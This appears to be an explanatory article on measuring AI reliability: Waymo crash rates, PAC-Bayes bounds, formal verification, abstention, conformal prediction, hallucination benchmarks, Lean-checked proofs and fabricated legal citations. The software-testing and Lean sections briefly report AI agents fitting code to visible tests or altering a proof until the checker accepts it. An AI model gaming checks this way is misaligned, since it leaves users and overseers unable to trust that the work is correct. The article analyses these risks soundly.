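Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, cyclists by 86% and motorcyclists by 82%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

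The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury count to account for crashes not reported to the police, which make up 32% of injury crashes by one national estimate.

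Even a small count of serious crashes can be enough to establish a difference from human drivers. The published reduction implies that Waymo had about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is 7.8 divided by the distance, or about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That is still 86% below the human benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference.

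Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance. At least one person has died in a crash that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Even if that were the only fatal crash, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the US rate. It would be surprising if serious injuries fell by 95% and deaths didn't fall at all, but that is an inference, and the count of deaths can't confirm it. Waymo also cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who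 started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver.

Critics reasonably object that the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The benchmark also includes old cars that lack modern safety features. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and still found 90% fewer injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on this research. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, and its results don't show how safely its cars drive in snow, which is rare in those cities.

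The correction for unreported crashes affects the size of the estimated benefit. In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Without the correction, the human benchmark for injury crashes would be about a third lower. The reduction would still be about 74%, but the estimated number of injury crashes prevented would fall from 841 to roughly 510.

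An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with smaller numbers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes that several companies had reported with their automation engaged. IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo discloses its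 mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. If no child is crossing, driving past a bus adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Earlier recalls followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 to 6 miles an hour and that the child's injuries were minor. Federal investigators opened inquiries.

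Waymo has strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on these streets, but it obtained most of that evidence after release. Before release, it relied on a safety case, a structured argument that sets out possible hazards, acceptance criteria and test results for each new version.

### Guarantees calculated from the training data

A vendor with few labelled images may not want to set any aside for testing. PAC-Bayes bounds offer a guarantee without a separate test set. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The classical bound for $M$ candidate rules treats them all alike, and its $\ln M$ becomes enormous for a large network. A PAC-Bayes bound lets the developer favour some rules, provided that the preferences are fixed before seeing the data. If simpler rules get more weight, so that a rule with a description of $b$ bits has a weight of $2^{-b}$,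 then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule satisfies

$$R_P(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the simplest case. The general version covers a random mixture of networks and replaces $b\ln 2$ with a measure of how far the mixture has moved from the original weights.

A network with billions of parameters usually takes billions of bits to describe, so the bound on its error exceeds 100%. Researchers get round this by freezing a model that somebody else has trained and describing only a small adjustment, called an adaptor. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, did this for five models with up to 8 billion parameters that judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. They shrank one adaptor for an 8-billion-parameter model to 80 bits by sharing and rounding its adjustable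 values.

At 95% confidence, the formula above adds about one percentage point to the training error of an 80-bit adaptor trained on the 300,567 examples in their largest dataset, and 19 points for one trained on the 792 examples in their smallest. LoRA, a standard adaptor, took at least 800,000 bits on the largest dataset, so the formula adds at least 96 points, which makes the guarantee worthless.

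Lamb and colleagues found the same pattern with a tighter formula. On the largest dataset, they could guarantee that the compact adaptors' error rates were at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model. They got no useful guarantee for the standard adaptors on any dataset. On test data, the compact adaptors' error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the standard ones, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to accept a somewhat less accurate judge.

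*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports useful bounds for standard LoRA adaptors on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which seems to contradict this, but the bounds are for individual tokens (chunks of text). A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, which makes $n$ much larger, and a limit on the average error per token isn't a limit on the share of answers that are wrong. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) has a similar restriction. It proves a limit on the gap between training and test performance, and this limit shrinks as language models grow, provided the amount of training text grows in proportion. This is a good explanation of why large models predict new text well, but a hospital can't use it to calculate how often a model will make false statements about patients.

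For the X-ray network, an ordinary test set is usually better, because it gives a precise estimate without requiring a compressed network. PAC-Bayes bounds are more attractive when labels are scarce. They also account for selection easily, since choosing among 20 versions after seeing the data adds only 5 bits to the network's description. The hospital should still check which error the bound limits. A program that always answers "no collapse" has a very short description and a training error of 5%, so with 20,000 images the bound would guarantee an error of at most about 6%. Applying the bound to the collapses alone would show that the program misses all of them.

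### Proving a property for every input in a region

Because testing can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates, a NASA page concludes that engineers must develop life-critical systems with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a chosen property for every input in a chosen region. Unlike a test, the proof doesn't rely on sampling, so it can cover infinitely many inputs.

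A tiny network shows how this works. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Take two of these and let

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

The task is to prove that $f(x)$ is never above 1.5 for $x$ between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $f$ lies between −1 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, so the verifier splits the region at $x = 1$, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit is 0 and $f(x) = x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$, so the property holds over the whole region.

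A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of "on" and "off", so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them. In 2017, Katz, Barrett, Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer did this for networks of that size with a method called Reluplex. They tested it on a version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. For this version, researchers had trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs, which describe the other aircraft's distance and direction and the two aircraft's speeds.

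One property was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this, for a stated range of distances and speeds, in all 42 networks to which it applied. They also found a counterexample to another property, which required one network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the two aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn. For some such inputs, the output was different. Ordinary testing might never have included those inputs. Some proofs took hours or days, and a few didn't finish.

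Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. Verifiers have since handled image networks with millions, and by 2022 the field's annual competition included one with about 138 million. But the properties proved for image networks are much more modest, typically that the answer stays the same when each pixel of one particular picture changes by a tiny amount. Language models are much larger, with billions of parameters, and it is hard to say what property a verifier should prove about them.

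The same difficulty affects X-rays. An engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" by numbers, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a collapsed lung. With such a definition, the hospital wouldn't need a network. The vendor can prove that slight changes in brightness don't alter the answer for a given image, but the same can be proved of a wrong answer.

### What invalidates each kind of evidence

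The table gives an example of how each claim about the X-ray network could fail after the vendor has done everything correctly.

| Claim | Distribution shift | Software update | Wrong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miss in 300 collapses | A new clinic sends smaller collapses | The result belongs to the old version | Radiologists confirmed only the collapses they could see |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The new images come from another distribution | The vendor must recalculate the bound | The bound limits all errors together and hides misses |
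| Formal proof | New images fall outside the region | The vendor must run the proof again | The property holds, but patients need something else |

A formal proof is the only one of these methods whose result still holds when the frequency of each input changes. If a property is proved for every input in a region, it still holds when a clinic sends ten times as many images from that region. But the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the region, and every image from a new scanner could fall outside it. The proof may also depend on exact arithmetic. In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that rounding errors on real computers can make a network fail on inputs for which a verifier has certified it as safe.

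A less obvious weakness of PAC-Bayes bounds is that the frozen model must not depend on the examples used to calculate the bound. If a vendor adapts a model that somebody else trained on the same public X-rays, the guarantee no longer follows, because the short description of the adaptor leaves out what the model learned from them.

Updates affect every kind of evidence. Pan and colleagues say developers should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases, which Waymo pools because each release alone has too few miles. Researchers commonly do the same for other car safety features. The pooled record is decent evidence about how Waymo develops its software, but applying the rule of three strictly would mean restarting the mile count at zero with each release. At 5 million miles a week, one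 release would have to run unchanged for 55 weeks to reach 275 million.

The hospital can test an update with less work than the first version took. It runs both versions on last year's 100,000 emergency images, about 5,000 of which show a collapse, and picks out the images that the old version flagged and the new one didn't. Suppose there are 40. A radiologist reads those 40 images instead of 6,000 and finds a collapse in 10. The new version's miss rate on last year's images is then at most 0.2 percentage points (10/5,000) higher than the old version's.

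## Letting the network decline to answer

In every test so far, the network answered for every X-ray. If it passes doubtful images to a radiologist, it will probably make fewer errors, but radiologists will have more work. The hospital has to decide how doubtful an image must be before the network passes it on, and check whether the network's scores identify the doubtful ones.

### When an answer is worth giving

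Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is $q$, an answer earns $q - (1-q)L$ on average, which is more than nothing when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If $L = 1$, the network should answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong, but if $L = 9$, it should answer only when the probability of being right is above 90%. The classical version of this rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters and published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

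The hospital's two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, so it needs two thresholds. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an image shows a collapse. As before, a miss is a loss of 100 units and a false alarm a loss of 1. Suppose a radiologist's reading counts as a loss of 0.5 and, for the moment, that radiologists are never wrong. The expected loss is then $100\eta$ for clearing the image, $1-\eta$ for raising an alarm and 0.5 for passing it to a radiologist. The network should clear the image if $\eta$ is below 0.5%, raise an alarm if $\eta$ is above 50% and pass the image on otherwise.

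The hospital's radiologists actually miss 8% of collapses and raise false alarms on 2% of other images. The table shows how much these errors matter, using the same bell curves as before for the network's scores.

| Rule | Images passed on | Yearly loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never pass on; alarm above 1% | 0 | 28,200 |
| Pass on from 0.5% to 50%, if radiologists were never wrong | 25,100 | 19,100 |
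| Pass on from 0.5% to 50%, with the real radiologists | 25,100 | 32,000 |
| Pass on from 0.57% to 5.3%, with the real radiologists | 16,700 | 24,200 |

If the hospital ignores its radiologists' errors when it sets the thresholds, it does worse than if the network never declined. Accounting for those errors lowers the upper threshold to 5.3%, because passing on an image that may well show a collapse gives a radiologist a chance to miss it. Even the last row is probably optimistic, since radiologists, like the network, may find the doubtful images harder than average.

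### Error against coverage

In a simpler arrangement, the network clears the images with the lowest scores and radiologists read the rest. Coverage is then the share of images the network clears. These figures follow from the earlier table of thresholds.

| Coverage | Collapses among the cleared images | Error rate on cleared images |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 5,000 | 5% |
| 95.4% | 1,371 | 1.4% |
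| 90.8% | 500 | 0.55% |
| 85.8% | 250 | 0.29% |
| 76.1% | 93 | 0.12% |
| 47.5% | 9 | 0.02% |

A buyer can ask any vendor for a plot of the error rate against coverage. If the network declined at random, the error rate would stay at 5% at every coverage, so how far it falls as coverage is reduced shows how well the network's scores separate easy images from hard ones. The hospital decided to tolerate 250 misses. At that limit, the network would clear about 86% of images and leave 14,250 for the radiologists, who would miss some of the collapses among them.

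Letting the network decline to answer doesn't help when it is confident and wrong. If it has learned only the scanner's mark, its scores at the second hospital don't differ between the 5,000 patients with a collapse and the healthy ones, so about 5% of the images it clears will still show a collapse, however few it clears.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed in 2021 that declining can also raise the error rate for some groups while lowering the average. Suppose the network is right about 60 of 100 older patients and wrong about 40, and that it is confident in most of the wrong answers because they come from a shortcut. If it withholds its 50 least confident answers, and 40 of those were right, it is left with 20 right and 30 wrong, so its error rate rises from 40% to 60%. The hospital should therefore ask for a separate curve for each large group.

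### Calibration, and why confidence fails under shift

The curve depends only on the order in which the network ranks the images. The threshold rule also requires the network to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If $L$ is 9 and the network is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, the rule lets it answer, and those answers lose an average of one point each ($0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$).

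Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in 2017 that the image networks of the time were often overconfident, and that a simple correction worked well. Developers divide the network's raw score $z$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before converting it to a probability. With two possible answers the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A score of 2.94 gives 95% when $T$ is 1 and 80% when $T$ is 2.1. Developers choose the $T$ that best fits labelled examples they kept out of training. With two answers, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the curve of error against coverage stays the same.

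Good calibration doesn't make a network useful. If 5% of emergency X-rays show a collapse, a network that gives every X-ray a 5% chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model that always answered wrongly and stated 0% confidence would also have no calibration error.

A temperature chosen on the old data may also be wrong for the new data. Label shift changes the probabilities in a predictable way. If 5% of images show a collapse in the emergency department and 1% do at check-ups, the odds of a collapse for any given image shrink by a factor of

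$$\frac{1/99}{5/95} \approx 0.19$$

so an image with a stated probability of 50% really has one of about 16%. The hospital can correct for this if it knows the new share of collapses.

Other shifts have no such formula. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that many networks built from units that output either their input or 0 become almost certain of some answer far from the training data. Once an input is far enough out, moving it further in the same direction changes the network's scores at a constant rate. If the gap between two answers' scores is 2, the confidence is 88%, and if moving five times as far out widens the gap to 10, the confidence is 99.995%. X-ray pixels have a limited range, so this can't quite happen at the hospital, but the proof shows that a network can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data.

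In an experiment published the same year, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues damaged test images by increasing amounts and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Calibration got worse as the damage increased. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images soon stopped helping, and averaging several separately trained networks generally worked best.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee even if the network's probabilities are badly wrong. The network produces a list of possible answers, and the list contains the right one with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. The split version works like this:

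1. Set aside $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new image, list every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

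Suppose the hospital sets aside nine images and wants the list to include the right answer 80% of the time. The scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. Since $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, the hospital uses the eighth smallest score, 0.60, and lists every answer that the network gives a probability of at least 40%. If the network gives a new image a 30% chance of showing a collapse, the list contains only "no collapse", and the network can answer. At 45%, the list contains both answers, so the image goes to a radiologist.

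The proof needs the nine old images and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Now score the new image in the same way, using its right answer, which nobody knows yet. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest of the ten, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The right answer is on the list exactly when the new score is no higher than the eighth smallest old score, and this happens exactly when the new score ranks eighth or lower among all ten. The probability is therefore 8/10. In general,

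$$\Pr[\text{right answer is on the list}] = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

and ties can only raise it. (Statisticians call this probability "coverage", which is not the same as the share of cases that the network answers.)

The proof does not depend on how good the network is. A useless network has the same guarantee, but its lists will usually contain both answers, so the radiologists will have to read nearly everything.

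More than 5% of a system's answers can be wrong even if it is sold with a "95% guarantee". The guarantee counts every image, including those for which the network lists both answers. Such a list is never wrong, so the errors all fall on the other images. If the network answers half the images, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong.

### Limits of the conformal guarantee

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so a system that listed only "no collapse" for every emergency X-ray would meet a 95% guarantee. The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate $\hat q$ from collapses alone. With 300 confirmed collapses and $\alpha$ at 5%, it takes the 286th smallest score, and the list will omit "collapse" for at most 5% of future collapses. It can do the same for any group of patients it can identify, if it has enough labelled images of that group.

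The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With any one set of 300 collapses, the real rate will usually lie between 2.5% and 7.5%. A hospital that wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5% should take the 292nd smallest score instead, which makes the lists longer.

A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the patient in front of her. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) examined why no method can usefully provide one without further assumptions. If a method were guaranteed to include the right answer 95% of the time for every possible image, whatever the distribution, it would rarely give a single answer. The data almost certainly contain no exact copy of a new image, so they would look the same whether or not that image shows a collapse. The guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the method must list "collapse" and "no collapse" at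 least 95% of the time each. To do better, we have to assume that similar images have similar answers, as with the infant X-rays.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, because a new image from another scanner isn't exchangeable with the old ones. If the total variation distance between old and new cases is 10 percentage points, a 95% guarantee can fall to 85%. For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed in 2019 weighting the old scores by the same ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$ that corrects a test result. At the clinic with mostly older patients, an older patient's score would count 16 times as much as a younger patient's. The right weights restore the guarantee. But no weight exists for a kind of image that never occurred in the old data, and the hospital would most like the network to decline to answer on such images.

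### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can look for images unlike those in training. The simplest kind, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in a 2017 paper, flags an image when the network gives no class a high probability. Others measure how far the network's internal values for the new image are from those for the training images. A third kind uses a model of the distribution of training images and flags any image that this model gives a low probability.

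The last idea can fail badly, although it sounds the safest. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher probability densities to photographs of house numbers than to their own training pictures. A bell curve in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 32 standard deviations away. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would therefore accept an input at the centre, even though nothing in the training data resembled it.

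Detectors that use the network's internal values can miss what the network misses. If the network has learned to read only the scanner's mark, its internal values for an unmarked image with a line may be almost the same as for a healthy patient's image, so the detector wouldn't flag it. Detectors can also flag correct answers, because the network may read images from a new scanner perfectly well.

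The hospital can use the ranking method from conformal prediction to set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 5% of familiar images. But it can't control how many unfamiliar images the detector catches unless it knows what they will look like. Even a detector that catches 90% of them may be tiresome to use, because if 1% of images come from a new scanner, only about 15% of the flagged images will be unfamiliar, by the same arithmetic as for the alarms at check-ups.

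Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when more training data would let a detector approach the best performance possible. In their setting, the detector is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mix of familiar examples and unfamiliar ones from an unknown distribution. They proved that detection isn't learnable in this sense if the unfamiliar examples can come from any distribution.

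The problem is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. Suppose 2% of training images are blurred, and a faulty scanner will produce 10,000 of next year's 100,000 images. If all the faulty images are blurred, a detector should flag blurred images, since 10,000 of them will be faulty and only 1,800 ordinary. If the faulty images are completely black instead, flagging blurred images would catch no faulty ones and wrongly flag 1,800 ordinary ones. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector will do worse than the best possible detector in at least one of them, however many ordinary images the hospital collects.

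Fang and colleagues proved some impossibility results even for cases with no overlap. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as a finite number of possible inputs combined with a rich enough set of rules. They argued that some assumptions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The hospital can also avoid their setting by collecting unlabelled images from the new scanner before using the network there, since PQ learning uses such images to determine when the network should abstain.

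### Scoring that rewards a language model for declining

A language model can decline by writing "I don't know", but developers have had little reason to train it to do so. On a test that counts only right answers, a model can gain points by guessing but not by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for uncertainty, and very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

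The main experiment put the same questions to four larger models, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and declines otherwise. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
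| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy. Whether it is worthwhile depends on $L$. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones, so the check is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, so its check is worthwhile if $L$ is above about a quarter. Many wrong answers passed the check because a model can make the same mistake twice.

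The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, telling the models that declining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. By the threshold rule, these correspond to an $L$ of 0, 1, 3 or 9. This alone improved the models' judgement. With $L$ at 1, where a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −1, GPT-5's score without the check rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 30 and 26.

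When the researchers stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The gain at zero penalty isn't evidence about abstention, because there they had changed the check to pick the better of the two answers and never decline. Models nearly always declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With $L$ at 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question.

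Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question is a sensible change to benchmarks, and a hospital could put the same instruction in the text it sends the model with every query. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a penalty, so tests without one are still useful for showing how a model behaves when it has to infer the stakes.

### Results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions and leaves out ones that had become too easy.

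The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it sets $L$ at 1. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model doesn't get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly answered} + \text{declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly. These wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right. Mistaking that 57% for the share of all questions it answers wrongly would overstate its errors almost fivefold.

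The lowest rates are near 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting. Figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Argon's accuracy at 48%. The only indication of Carbon's accuracy on the medium setting is a news article, Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026), which places it among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. The shares of wrong answers in the table are differences between rounded figures, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

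| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4% | 38% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Models have improved a great deal on this test since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported the first results in November 2025. At that time, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above zero.

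The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own. A model could get 0% by declining everything, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable declined one percentage point fewer of the questions and answered those correctly, with no other changes, its rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis's overall model ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the extra right answers would slightly lower Fable's total.

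Per 100 questions, Argon gives 31 fewer right answers than Fable and about 10 fewer wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3 times the reward for a right one, and Argon is better if the penalty is larger. With a penalty $L$ of 9, Argon would score about 30 and Fable about −29. Fable might decline more often if the prompt stated the penalty, as the four models in the SimpleQA experiment did, so −29 probably understates the score it could achieve.

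Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the earlier version of the test was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a much weaker model overall. This suggests that Argon declines some questions it could have answered correctly, though it may also miss some right answers because it knows less.

The threshold rule sets no penalty for declining, but in a hospital, unanswered questions make work for staff. If a nurse has to look up each one, and each lookup deducts 0.3 points, Argon loses 15 points for its 50 unanswered questions and Fable loses fewer than 3 for its 9. The hospital should then prefer Argon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4 times what a right one earns.

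## Checking outputs and limiting the harm of wrong ones

A network that refers its doubtful cases to someone else still gets some of the others wrong, so the hospital needs ways to catch wrong answers or limit the harm they do. A check that takes little effort can make even a very high error rate tolerable, as the memo example showed, but only if the check is also reliable.

The more often a network is wrong, the more reliable the check on its outputs has to be. Suppose a network writes 1,000 attempted proofs and only one is right. A checker that accepts every right proof and 1% of wrong ones will accept about 11 proofs, and about 91% of those will be wrong. If it instead accepts only one in a million wrong proofs, about one in 1,000 of the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

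### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check proofs in Lean, a language in which every step must follow by a fixed rule from an axiom or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel checks each step, and it makes no difference who wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released only Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No referee could read that much, but dozens of people compiled the code within a day. The communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Rubinstein separately showed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November,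 a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it in five hours.

Checking a formal proof has long taken little work compared with writing one. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

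An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. A sound kernel would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept its proof.

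Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so. For other results, the statement is long. The one for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

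The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. The community then put the statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

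A Lean proof doesn't certify the written argument that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal theorem is still proved, so someone who only needs the result can use it. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written version has to check that step separately.

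### What software tests leave out

Programmers can also check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Like a Lean check, a test takes very little effort to repeat, but it provides no direct evidence about other inputs. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass when there are too few tests. They used about 80 times as many tests for a popular set of programming problems. The share of problems that GPT-4 solved fell from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests was wrong. Models have improved greatly since then, but too few tests would still overstate a newer model's success.

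Retrying makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass its tests. An agent that rewrites a program until it passes will sometimes produce one that works only on those tests, much as a developer who tries many networks on one test set ends up fitting that set. Hiding some tests from the agent helps, as does preventing it from editing the tests.

### Fabricated citations in court

For most work, the only available check is review by a person. Legal citations are quick to check, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Yet courts keep finding citations of cases that don't exist. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

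Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of such decisions from around the world. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by then. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, though some decisions will probably reach the database late. Charlotin credits most of the fall to better models and tools.

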